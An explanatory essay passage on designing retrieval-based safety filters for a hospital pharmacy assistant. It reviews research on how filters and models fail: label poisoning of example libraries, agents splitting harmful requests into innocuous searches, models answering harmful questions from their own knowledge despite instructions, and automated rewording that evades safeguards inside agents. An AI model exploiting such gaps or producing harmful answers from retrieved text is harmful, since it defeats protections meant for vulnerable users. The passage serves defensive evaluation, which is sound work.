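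Even a small library made a large difference. Averaged over I2P++ and eight versions of it altered with typos and similar changes, the score was 0.235 with the original library, 0.501 with 212 new examples and 0.677 with all 1,691. If the pharmacist from the earlier calculation reviewed the 300 or so leaflet passages that the filter flags, the pharmacy would have a library close in size to the set of 212. Exempting content requires the same review, but here the results become examples for the filter to consider.

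### What happens when the labels change

If the filter simply followed its examples, adding a "safe" example would amount to exempting content. In an experiment that helps settle whether it does, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the original library, removed the explanations, and ran the CoPro test again.

The filter almost always followed false labels that marked safe text as unsafe, but rarely followed those that marked unsafe text as safe. Its classification flipped to unsafe for 99.49% of 8,184 safe texts, and to safe for only 12.29% of 9,076 unsafe texts. With this filter, then, a "safe" example is much weaker than an exemption, while an "unsafe" example nearly guarantees a block.

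Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they think left the model with a memory of unsafe content. Their own fine-tuning on CoPro could have contributed. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that filters trained on a fixed set of policies overfit to them and are too cautious under policies they haven't seen.

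The experiment was extreme because the filter had identified the unsafe texts almost perfectly before the swap, and the new labels were wrong. The overdose paragraph is borderline, and a "safe" label on it would be right, so the filter's classification of it may well be easier to change. But the pharmacy still couldn't promise the nurse that the paragraph would get through, as it could with an exemption by content if the passage matched.

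Class-RAG also cannot tell the nurse from the visitor when they type the same words, because it fetches the same four examples for both. To separate them, the pharmacy would need to include the user's role and earlier messages in the text that the filter embeds and reads. The library would also need examples of both kinds, such as a logged-in nurse asking for a maximum dose and an anonymous visitor asking for it after a message about seeing no way forward. Chen and colleagues tested single prompts, so how well this would work is an open question.

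### Fetching the policy

The system can retrieve rules instead of examples. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, built a hate-speech filter this way at Contextual AI. The store holds passages from a detailed written policy that includes definitions, explanations and borderline cases. For each post, the system fetches the relevant passages, and a language model decides whether the post breaks the policy. The system returns a verdict, the category of violation, the target of the hate and an explanation. Editing the policy changes what the filter does.

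On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test posts, the system had an F1 score of 0.988. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. OpenAI's moderation model, restricted to its hate categories, scored slightly higher, at 0.996. Willats and colleagues also tested a policy change by adding three groups to the list of protected identities: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters. On 1,380 new posts about these groups, their system scored 0.972, while OpenAI's model in its hate-only setting fell to 0.923 and Llama Guard in its equivalent setting fell from 0.887 to 0.420. The system's advantage over the best competitor was small, however, because OpenAI's model with all its categories switched on scored 0.968 without any edit.

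They then did the reverse, removing one group at a time from the list, which is close to what the pharmacy wants. The system followed these edits well. With furries removed, it let through 456 of 460 posts about them, including the hateful ones. Unlike Class-RAG in the label experiment, this filter became more permissive when its list was changed to allow more.

The edits also weakened the filter for a group that was still on the list. Before any group was removed, the filter caught 94% of the hateful posts about Trump voters. It caught 86% when the researchers removed furries and 85% when they removed homeless people. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused the drop. A hospital that adds a clause permitting overdose signs in leaflets could likewise weaken its filter on self-harm messages, even if the clause doesn't mention them. It should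 keep a fixed set of test cases, including messages like the visitor's, and run all of them after every edit.

Retrieval can also miss the clause that matters. If one passage of the policy forbids information on overdose and another, ten pages later, makes an exception for patient leaflets, the search may return only the first. The filter would then block the leaflet and cite a real rule. The filter could instead be given the whole policy each time, as *AdaGuard* (2026) does with its list of rules. It would then have more to read, and *LPG* (2026) notes that reasoning explicitly through a long policy takes too much computation for a filter that has to be fast. Even with the right clause, the filter may reach the wrong verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for filters that read their policy at run time, leaves open whether they can execute one reliably.

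The answering model can look up the policy too. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), the model has a tool for fetching safety rules. Its instructions are to try to help, look up the relevant clauses if a request seems to violate them, and then decide whether the request is harmful or normal. This affects the model's refusals but not the filter's blocks.

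### A document that triggers a block

Retrieval-Augmented Rejection, which Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025) present in *RAR*, uses the retrieval system itself to screen questions, without a separate classifier. The operator adds "negative documents" to the ordinary knowledge store. These describe harmful intentions but need not contain actual instructions, and their metadata marks them for rejection. When a question comes in, the system runs its usual search. If the results include enough negative documents, or one ranks high enough, the system rejects the question before the answering model sees it.

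The operator chooses the rule, which might reject a question if two of the top five results are negative, if any of the top three is, or if a negative document's similarity score passes a threshold. In their experiment, Buonocore and Parimbelli set the limits at half of the results and at first place in the ranking.

They tested it on held-out questions from HarmfulQA, a set of questions on topics from medicine to history, with these results.

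| System | Unsafe questions stopped | Safe questions allowed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | 88.8% | 73.0% | 0.788 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by its own refusals | 69.4% | 93.3% | 0.822 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 97.8% | 0.779 |
| RAR, then Claude | 90.8% | 71.9% | 0.790 |

RAR stopped more unsafe questions than the other two separate systems, but it also blocked more than a quarter of the safe ones. If ten of the pharmacy's 1,000 daily questions were harmful and these rates held, RAR would catch about nine of them and block about 267 legitimate questions. That would probably make it unusable on a ward. The thresholds were deliberately strict, and looser ones would block fewer questions.

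RAR only adds blocks, so nothing in it is strictly an exemption. But Buonocore and Parimbelli suggest that an operator who sees harmless questions rejected should add or refine legitimate "positive documents". These can displace negative documents from the search results, so every new leaflet on overdose makes it a little harder for a question about overdose to trigger a block. A pharmacist who uploads three leaflets may loosen the public website's safety rule without knowing it. The pharmacy could avoid this by searching the negative documents separately, with their own similarity threshold. It should also keep negative documents that don't trigger a block from reaching the answering model as reference material.

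### Votes, and evidence before permission

A newer filter follows its library much more closely than Class-RAG does. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built it for the social platform Xiaohongshu, where it judges posts that set men and women against each other. One model reduces each post to a structured summary that keeps the wording most likely to matter. The system then fetches the 16 most similar past cases, and these vote. Each case i has its own threshold τᵢ and votes only if its similarity sᵢ to the new post reaches it:

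n(label) = number of fetched cases with that label and sᵢ ≥ τᵢ

The label with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the label whose cases are more similar to the post on average. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. No language model classifies the post after the vote, so relabelling the cases directly changes the outcome.

Lu and colleagues tested this with new exemption rules that moved some posts to a lower risk level. One rule covered educational content about the law or about preventing risk. Directly or indirectly, the rules changed the correct label of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's precision, averaged over four risk levels, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. Class-RAG's precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, and its recall from 78.6% to 66.1%.

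This fits the earlier finding that Class-RAG is slow to accept a more lenient label. However, the comparison is weaker than it looks because Lu and colleagues don't explicitly say that they relabelled Class-RAG's library after the change, and its drop would be expected if they didn't.

CaseLaw's responsiveness to labels makes it vulnerable to wrong ones, because its vote counts a wrong label as much as a right one. Class-RAG's resistance to "safe" labels frustrates a pharmacist with a legitimate exception, but it protects against a wrong label. Embeddings also often miss negation, so under CaseLaw a leaflet altered to reverse a warning could attract the same votes as the original, and no model reads the sentence afterwards to catch the change.

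Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, take a more cautious approach to permissive rules. Their system, from Google and Seoul National University, leaves an existing filter unchanged and learns from mistakes that users report. A language model turns the reports into general rules, each recommending either "allow" or "refuse". The system counts how often later feedback supports a rule (s) and how often it contradicts it (c), and computes

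confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how reliable the rule might be, given those counts, and a low quantile gives a pessimistic estimate. The filter receives a general rule only if the rule's confidence reaches a threshold, which can be higher for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules.

Suppose the pharmacy sets δ at 0.05. With no reports against it, a rule has a confidence of only 0.22 after one supporting report and 0.76 after ten. If "refuse" rules need a confidence of 0.7 and "allow" rules need 0.9, a "refuse" rule takes effect after eight supporting reports and an "allow" rule after 28, provided no reports contradict them. The filter works as it did before until a rule takes effect.

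LiSA also writes narrower rules where similar cases, such as the nurse's and the visitor's questions, have received opposite labels. These rules skip the confidence test, which would suppress the exceptions they describe, and the filter receives them with their counts as evidence. Kim and colleagues report that the system improved on the original filter in simulated use and held up when 20% of the reports had the wrong label. They tested it on privacy and harmful actions by AI agents, so a pharmacy would need its own trial. The pharmacy should also consider who may send reports, since random mistakes are easier to withstand than a group of people making the same false complaint.

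### Better judgement or just more blocking?

The pharmacy turned to this option because its filter blocks too much. But in several experiments, retrieval mainly made filters catch more harmful content and flag more content overall. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) compared several ways of finding abusive messages. GPT-3.5 with retrieved moderation examples had the highest recall, at 96.9%, but its precision was 49.2%, so about half of the messages it flagged were harmless. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model would probably use the examples better.

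*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) is closer to the pharmacy's problem, because it measured how well six models recognised signs of risk in what users wrote. Retrieval improved F1 in 38 of 42 comparisons. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, recognised only 2.7% of messages about abuse towards a child without retrieval. Retrieval raised the share of messages about panic attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught from 56.3% to 86.1%, but lowered its precision on them from 90.7% to 63.5%. Several models also classified more harmless messages as risky when they used retrieval. A filter with retrieval would be more likely to notice the visitor's distress, and perhaps also more likely to mistake the nurse for somebody in danger.

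Retrieval doesn't guarantee a better filter, either. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on five benchmarks of model answers. Its versions of Class-RAG and RAR had average F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.66 for detecting unsafe answers. Llama Guard 3, which retrieves nothing, scored 0.75, and another trained filter, WildGuard, scored 0.86. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Class-RAG did much better than Llama Guard on social media posts. Both teams were promoting a rival method. Bei and colleagues also tested Class-RAG on answers, though Chen and colleagues had designed it for prompts, and ran it on a 3-billion-parameter model instead of Meta's 8-billion one. The pharmacy can't infer from either result how such a filter would do on leaflets.

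PolicyMem itself keeps policies in a store outside the classifier, but in a different form. It represents each policy p as a small set of directions U_p in a vector space, and measures how much of a text's vector z lies along them:

e_p = ‖U_pᵀ z‖²

The verdict depends on these measurements for all the policies. When the researchers added a new benchmark's policies to the store without any labelled examples from that benchmark, detection reached 92% of the level they got from training on all the benchmarks together. But the entries describe kinds of harm, so the store has no obvious place for a statement that something is permitted.

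Adding text to a filter's input also carries a risk. She et al. found that even ordinary documents can change a filter's verdict, and retrieved examples and clauses could do the same. Class-RAG is trained with such examples, which should help, but a filter trained without them may behave unpredictably.

### The library as a target and a hidden policy

Critics can object that the library becomes a target. Anyone who can edit it can change the filter's decisions about texts they have never touched, whereas poisoning a leaflet affects only the answers that use it. The label experiment suggests that in Class-RAG, false "unsafe" labels would do the most damage, by blocking useful answers, but in a voting system false "safe" labels could do as much damage. The library therefore needs tighter access controls than the knowledge store, and keeping the two together, as RAR does, is a mistake if many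 people can add documents.

The other complaint is that a library of labelled examples amounts to a policy nobody has agreed to. The hospital's board may approve a two-page policy on patient information, while the filter follows several thousand examples that junior staff added one at a time. Some of the labels will contradict the board's policy, and people who read only the policy won't know that.

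Supporters can point out that a conventional filter's policy is much harder to inspect, because it is stored in weights that nobody at the pharmacy can read or correct, while a pharmacist can look through a library's texts and labels. Whether anybody does so depends on how the pharmacy runs the library, and Lu and colleagues describe a fairly complete routine. Twenty moderators labelled the first cases in five rounds, with a second, blind review of a random tenth of each round. If the reviewers agreed with fewer than 95% of the labels, the batch went back for correction. New cases from daily use stay in a separate store until a sample passes the same test. When the policy changes, moderators search for affected cases by keyword and by similarity, relabel them, and keep a versioned record of the changes.

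As with the leaflets, the pharmacy needs to keep old versions of the library. If the visitor received the overdose paragraph last Tuesday, an investigator needs to see what the library contained that day. The pharmacy can also restore an earlier version if an edit goes wrong.

A pharmacy doesn't have twenty moderators, but two pharmacists could label a few hundred passages independently and discuss the ones they disagree on. They would also have to keep the labels balanced and limit near-duplicates. In Lu and colleagues' tests, average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. The pharmacy's review would produce about 296 safe passages and four harmful ones, many of them repeating the same advice about overdose, so the library would probably be unbalanced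 and repetitive unless somebody removed near-duplicates and added harmful examples from elsewhere. Even a well-kept library helps only with cases that resemble its contents. *CARO* (2026) makes a similar criticism of drawing cases from a fixed database and trains a model to reason by analogy instead.

A filter can also cite the examples behind each decision, though how useful this is depends on the design. With CaseLaw, the cases that voted fully explain the label. With RAR, the operator can trace a block to the documents that triggered it. Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG to name the examples it relied on, but in operation they save time by stopping its output after one word, before it names any. The system can still log the four examples it retrieved, which shows an auditor what the filter was given but not what determined its decision. Willats and colleagues' system writes an explanation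 that refers to the policy. This is easier to read than a list of cases, but a language model's explanation isn't always an accurate account of how it reached its verdict.

### Checking an answer against its sources

Retrieved passages can also inform a check on the answer itself. For its grounding check, NVIDIA's tutorial uses AlignScore, a model that rates how consistent a claim is with a given context. One common way to score a whole answer is to split it into sentences s₁ to sₙ, find the passage that best supports each one, and take the average:

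G = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ a(pᵢ, sⱼ)

Here a(pᵢ, sⱼ) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well passage pᵢ supports sentence sⱼ. The system blocks or replaces the answer if G falls below a threshold the operator chooses.

Like verbatim coverage, an average can hide one dangerous sentence. If nine of ten sentences are fully supported and the tenth gives an invented dose and scores 0, then G = 0.9, and the answer passes at a threshold of 0.8. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would catch the invented dose, but would also block more good answers because of harmless sentences such as "I hope this helps." The pharmacy could apply the stricter rule only to sentences that contain a number.

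NVIDIA's example runs the grounding check and Llama Guard as separate output rails. It also has a script that turns on the grounding check when the user asks about a report. A pharmacy that copied the example would have to extend that script to questions about medicines, or the doses in its answers might not be checked for grounding.

Both rails are necessary because a grounding check measures whether the sources support an answer, not whether the answer is safe. An answer that repeats a dangerous dose from a planted document is fully supported, as are the adult dose that the parent receives and the overdose paragraph that the visitor receives. A high grounding score could still inform the safety filter, which might reasonably treat a flagged sentence differently if it closely follows an approved leaflet. But the score shouldn't decide the outcome by itself, because the grounding check would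 then be exempting content from the filter.

The grounding check can also block a reply that the visitor needs. A visitor in crisis should get a message of support and a way to reach a person, but the leaflet may contain neither. Such a reply would have a low grounding score, so the system could block it and send a preset error message instead. To prevent this, the pharmacy would have to write the support message in advance, have the committee approve it, and exempt it from the grounding check, even though the system was designed to have no exemptions.

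## Does a safe document make a safe answer?

The pharmacy could extend the exemption for its leaflets to answers, so that the output filter lets an answer through if every passage behind it came from the committee. This would stop the filter from blocking a good paraphrase of the overdose paragraph, but it assumes that safe documents lead to safe answers. An answer also depends on the question and on what the model learned in training, and several experiments show how much these can matter.

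### Unsafe answers from safe passages

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a word-matching search ranked highest. They assumed that no system should answer any of these questions, and used the filter Llama Guard 2 to judge the responses. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with documents. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The number of harm categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

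The obvious explanation is that the search found harmful paragraphs. To test this, the researchers labelled each set of five paragraphs, counting a set as unsafe if at least one paragraph contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama Guard 2 raised too many false alarms on documents, so they required a second model to agree and then checked the flagged documents by hand. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions that came with safe sets and 31.5% of those that came with unsafe sets. Its overall rate was therefore

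0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 ≈ 0.075 + 0.017 ≈ 0.092

The first term, for safe documents, makes up about 82% of the total. About 420 of Llama-3-8B's roughly 510 unsafe answers followed documents with nothing harmful in them. A rule that exempted answers from filtering when their documents were safe would have let all 420 through.

Unsafe documents quadrupled the rate of unsafe answers, but they were too rare to account for most of the problem. If a perfect retrieval filter had replaced every unsafe set of documents with a safe one, and the model had then behaved as it did with the other safe sets, its rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

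The other models varied widely. These are some of the results.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents | Share of unsafe answers that followed safe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 84.2% |
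| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 71.2% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 89.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed low throughout, at about 1% overall with documents. Gemma-7B also looks fairly safe, but An and colleagues found that it was bad at using documents. They gave the models 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma refused 22.2% and answered 42.5% correctly, while every other model refused less than 5% and answered more than 60% correctly. A model that can't find the maximum dose in a leaflet is unlikely to misuse the leaflet, but it also can't give the nurse the dose.

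These rates apply only to harmful questions, which should be a small share of those the pharmacy's assistant receives. Suppose again that ten of its 1,000 daily questions are harmful. At the rates in this test, Llama-3-8B would give about one unsafe answer a month without documents and nearly one a day with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would give about one every ten days with documents. The real numbers would depend on the leaflets, which cover far fewer subjects than Wikipedia but contain more information about overdoses.

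The committee's approval also guarantees less than the label in this experiment, because An and colleagues checked each set of paragraphs against the specific question, which the committee can't do in advance.

However, some answers that counted as unsafe in the test might be fine in a pharmacy. The 16 categories include unauthorised medical advice, which could cover correctly stating a dose. Similarly, An and colleagues say that answering a legal question from a store of statutes may not violate a rule against practising law without authorisation.

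### How a safe document leads to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. In some answers, the model had repurposed the documents. One document described how police use GPS trackers to follow fleeing cars, and the model turned this into advice on escaping the police. Another explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a speech promoting denial. A model could repurpose the leaflet in the same way, because its warning tells readers what is dangerous.

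In other cases, the model added its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers tested how well models follow this instruction by pairing harmless questions with randomly chosen paragraphs. A model that relied entirely on the documents should get almost nothing right. Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, so it was clearly using what it had learned in training. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly. Yet An and colleagues report that even models like Llama-3-8B may draw on their own knowledge when they treat a question as safe. A pharmacy that tested its assistant only on ordinary questions could easily miss this.

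The researchers suspect this happens because safety training mostly uses questions without documents. A RAG prompt sets a different task, combining information from sources, and relevant documents may make the subject seem acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, it uses all its knowledge to help. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers leave testing it to future work.

A grounding check has a reasonable chance of catching the model's own additions, because no passage supports them. It would probably do worse on repurposed information, because the individual facts appear in the sources. Displaying the approved paragraph word for word would prevent both problems.

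Agentic RAG can also produce a harmful answer from safe documents. *COMPASS* (2026), which presents a training method for safer search agents, reports that an agent can split a harmful request into searches that each look harmless and then combine the results into a harmful answer. Each document could pass a check on its own, so an exemption based on checking documents one at a time would miss harm that appears only when the agent combines them.

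### Choosing the documents by hand

In An and colleagues' experiment, the documents depended on what the search returned. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) supplied the documents directly, without a search. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and tested five open models on 346 of them. Each model received each question under four conditions: with no documents, with an article that held at least part of the answer, with related articles that didn't, and with random articles on harmless subjects. A separate model checked that the related articles lacked the answer.

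They first measured accuracy, meaning whether the response gave the specific information the question asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 judged this by comparing each response with a reference answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 95–96% of a sample of 100.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
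| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Giving Llama-3.1-8B the article with the answer raised its correct responses from about 22 to about 143 of the 346. The article came from Wikipedia, which many operators would list as a trusted source. The experiment needed no planted document, and nobody had checked what each Wikipedia article might help someone do.

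An accurate response isn't necessarily harmful, since it may repeat a well-known fact about a historical event. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore measured harm separately, using three filters and counting a response as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates but rose and fell with them to some extent. All five models gave the most unsafe responses when they had the article with the answer, and the fewest when they had random articles.

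With related articles, the harm rates of Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their levels without documents, or fell below them. Phi's rate rose slightly but remained very low. Qwen's rose clearly, even though its accuracy barely changed. Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With related articles, it gave a disclaimer that they didn't contain the information, then answered anyway. With random articles, it gave only the disclaimer. This looks like the second of An and colleagues' routes, in which documents on the right subject prompt the model to use its own knowledge.

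Many of the refusals with random articles happened because the model couldn't find the answer. Such a model may well comply once the store contains the right document, so the low harm rate is less reassuring than it seems. This kind of refusal is also less useful to the visitor in distress. With articles about gardening, Phi-4 replied to one question that the documents didn't cover the subject. Without documents, it refused the same question by explaining that it concerned something dangerous and suggesting where to get support.

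When a document contained the answer to a harmless question, all five models found it at least 82% of the time. Poor reading therefore can't explain these results, although it did explain the older Gemma model's. The models that did best on harmless questions tended to give fewer accurate answers to harmful ones, but with only five models, this could be a coincidence.

### Why the two experiments differ

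An and colleagues found that safe documents greatly increased unsafe answers from most models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase only for Qwen. The two studies tested different models, but Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are close relatives, and related documents raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 7.9% in one while barely changing it in the other.

Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap. An and colleagues included requests for guides and speeches, for which a model can use almost any relevant document. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts and left out both specialised advice and direct requests for harmful content, so a model had fewer chances to repurpose a safe document.

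The two studies also defined "safe" slightly differently. An and colleagues looked for documents that contained unsafe answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had their checker grade whether each set of related articles contained all, part, or none of the answer, and kept only the sets with none. Some of the documents that An and colleagues counted as safe may therefore have contained useful fragments that a stricter check would have caught.

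The disagreement matters less for the pharmacy than it might appear, because even in the more favourable results, one of five models became more harmful when it read documents that lacked the answer. Nobody could have predicted which model from its behaviour without documents. Qwen was the third safest of the five with no documents and the least safe with related ones. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably remain the safest with it. That held for Phi-4 but would have misled anyone who chose Qwen.

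Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers to questions about suicide and self-harm when they had the article containing the answer. The other three models remained relatively safe on these subjects. This is probably the experiment's most relevant result for a public website that serves an overdose leaflet.

### How far the judges agree

Both experiments relied on software to decide what was harmful, and the judges often disagreed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

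κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance is important because most responses are harmless, so two judges can agree most of the time by flagging very little. Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of the responses and WildGuard 19.6%. If they had flagged at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 72% of cases. Their kappa was 0.66, which corresponds to agreeing on about 90%. ShieldGemma agreed less with the other two, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48.

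The averages conceal larger differences between subjects. These are the shares of responses that each judge flagged as unsafe.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Drugs | 15.0% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Suicide | 11.8% | 22.5% | 18.0% |

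Much of this is probably disagreement about policy rather than individual responses. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of these obviously includes fraud. A pharmacy that used it as an output filter would have a fairly sensitive check on answers about suicide and almost no check on answers about scams.

The judges also passed some responses for poor reasons. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found accurate answers, typically about nonviolent crimes or historical events, that probably should have been flagged. In other cases, the model said the information was for educational purposes only and then went into detail.

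An and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 agreed with another judge 85% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each judge flagged a response. If both flagged half, the kappa would be 0.70. If both flagged a tenth, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be only about 0.17. The comparison may also be biased. An answer that draws on documents about malware or car chases will contain more alarming words than a plain refusal, so the judge may have flagged some harmless summaries. This could have inflated the 7.9%, though it seems unlikely to explain a rise from 0.3%.

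Agreement was higher in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), where GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5 for how far they carried out a stated harmful request. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's in 86% of 400 cases, with a kappa of 0.74, and judges based on Claude and Gemini agreed with GPT-4o about as well. Checking for one stated harm may be easier than applying a general policy, as a filter does. The responses also came from a different experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

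The direction of the main results doesn't seem to depend on which judge is used. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, all three judges showed broadly the same pattern across models and conditions when averaged over many responses, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### Does any document make a model less safe?

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five models on their own with RAG agents built on the same models, some searching Wikipedia and others the open web. Four were small open models and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator model scored each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer responses.

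Searching made the models refuse fewer harmful prompts. On one of the two prompt sets, Llama 3.2 3B refused 82% without search, 65% with Wikipedia and about 62% with the web. Its safety score fell from 4.71 to 4.29 with Wikipedia and about 4.18 with the web. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 75% to 68% with Wikipedia and 57% with one of the web agents. On the other set, the drops were very small for some models, and Llama 3.2's safety score stayed above 4.8 with both kinds of search.

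According to the paper's summary, agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than models that have no retrieval and have had their refusals removed. The paper's results support this mainly for social bias. On harmful prompts, the models with their refusals removed scored worse than the agents in nearly every comparison.

Yu and colleagues also varied how much the Wikipedia agent read. A single document caused most of the loss in safety, and searching up to four times with ten documents each time added little. Better search didn't make the agent less safe. They conclude that the mere presence of retrieved content changes how the model behaves.

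That goes too far, because all five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* became safer with random articles in the prompt. The agents in Yu and colleagues' experiment searched for material relevant to the question, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of having a document from the effect of having a relevant one. The agents were also instructed to search, fetch and summarise, while the models on their own were not. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may override safety training.

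Instructions might also be part of the remedy. The researchers told some agents to consider legal, ethical and safety concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. This raised the refusal rate of one web agent built on Llama 3.2 from 61% back to 82%, the rate without search. It made almost no difference for one of the web agents built on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. A pharmacy could easily try these instructions, but it would have to test whether they worked.

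Yu and colleagues' most encouraging result for the pharmacy comes from 250 harmless prompts, on which Llama 3.2 scored 4.39 for safety on its own and 4.45 with web search, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that a safe leaflet usually leads to a safe answer when the nurse asks an ordinary question. An exemption for answers would go wrong mainly on risky questions, so a rule based only on the documents omits the most important information, which is how risky the question is.

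### Harmful text in a harmless task

The opposite case is a harmless request about a harmful text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,357 harmful texts. They asked each model to perform nine ordinary tasks on every text, such as translating, summarising or explaining it. OpenAI's moderation model judged the responses.

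Averaged over the models, 51.2% of the translations and 40.0% of the summaries were harmful, compared with 7.1% of new posts on the same topic, a task that depends more on the model's own knowledge. Over all nine tasks, the average harmful share was 4.3% for Llama 3, 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4 Turbo but had a higher rate, so a later model isn't necessarily more cautious with harmful text.

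The Llama 3 in this test is the 8-billion-parameter model whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% in An and colleagues' experiment. It was the least likely of the nine models to process a harmful text, yet it gave harmful answers from safe documents. A pharmacy that tested its model with only harmful texts or only safe documents could badly misjudge it.

It is debatable whether a faithful translation of harmful text counts as a failure. Chu and colleagues compare the models to professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. OpenAI's Model Spec is more permissive and lets a model transform some restricted text that the user supplies. A hospital may prefer OpenAI's approach because the harmful texts include statements of intent to self-harm, and a doctor may urgently need a translation of such a statement from a patient.

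This experiment doesn't directly measure retrieval, because the users supplied the texts themselves. In a RAG system, an input filter that checks only the question would allow "Please summarise the guidance on this medicine." If the retrieved document contained something harmful, the model might well repeat it in the summary, and only the retrieval and output filters could catch it. Exempting the answer from filtering because of its source would leave only the retrieval filter.

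As with the search agents, instructions had some effect. When Chu and colleagues told models to check a text for safety before translating it, harmful responses fell substantially. All 94 texts in this test were hateful, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

### What is known about newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are old, and none of the four studies shows how a frontier model released in 2026 handles harmful questions when it has retrieved documents. An and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and small open models from about the same period or slightly later. Indira Saravanan and Fraser published in 2026 but also tested small open models. They left out commercial models because sending hundreds of harmful questions would violate the providers' terms of service, and they invited researchers with internal access to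 run the test. Chu and colleagues included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, but tested them without retrieval.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-6-Luna and other models inside agents for scientific work, which surround a model with tools and instructions. DrugAgent raised compliance with direct harmful requests by 70 percentage points, to 72%, while STELLA left it unchanged or slightly lower. An automated method that rewords harmful requests until a model complies succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38–60% when the same model ran inside an agent. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure rose from 2% to 8–30%. The agents differed in more than retrieval, so documents may have had little to do with these changes. But newer models evidently don't keep the same level of safety in every system.

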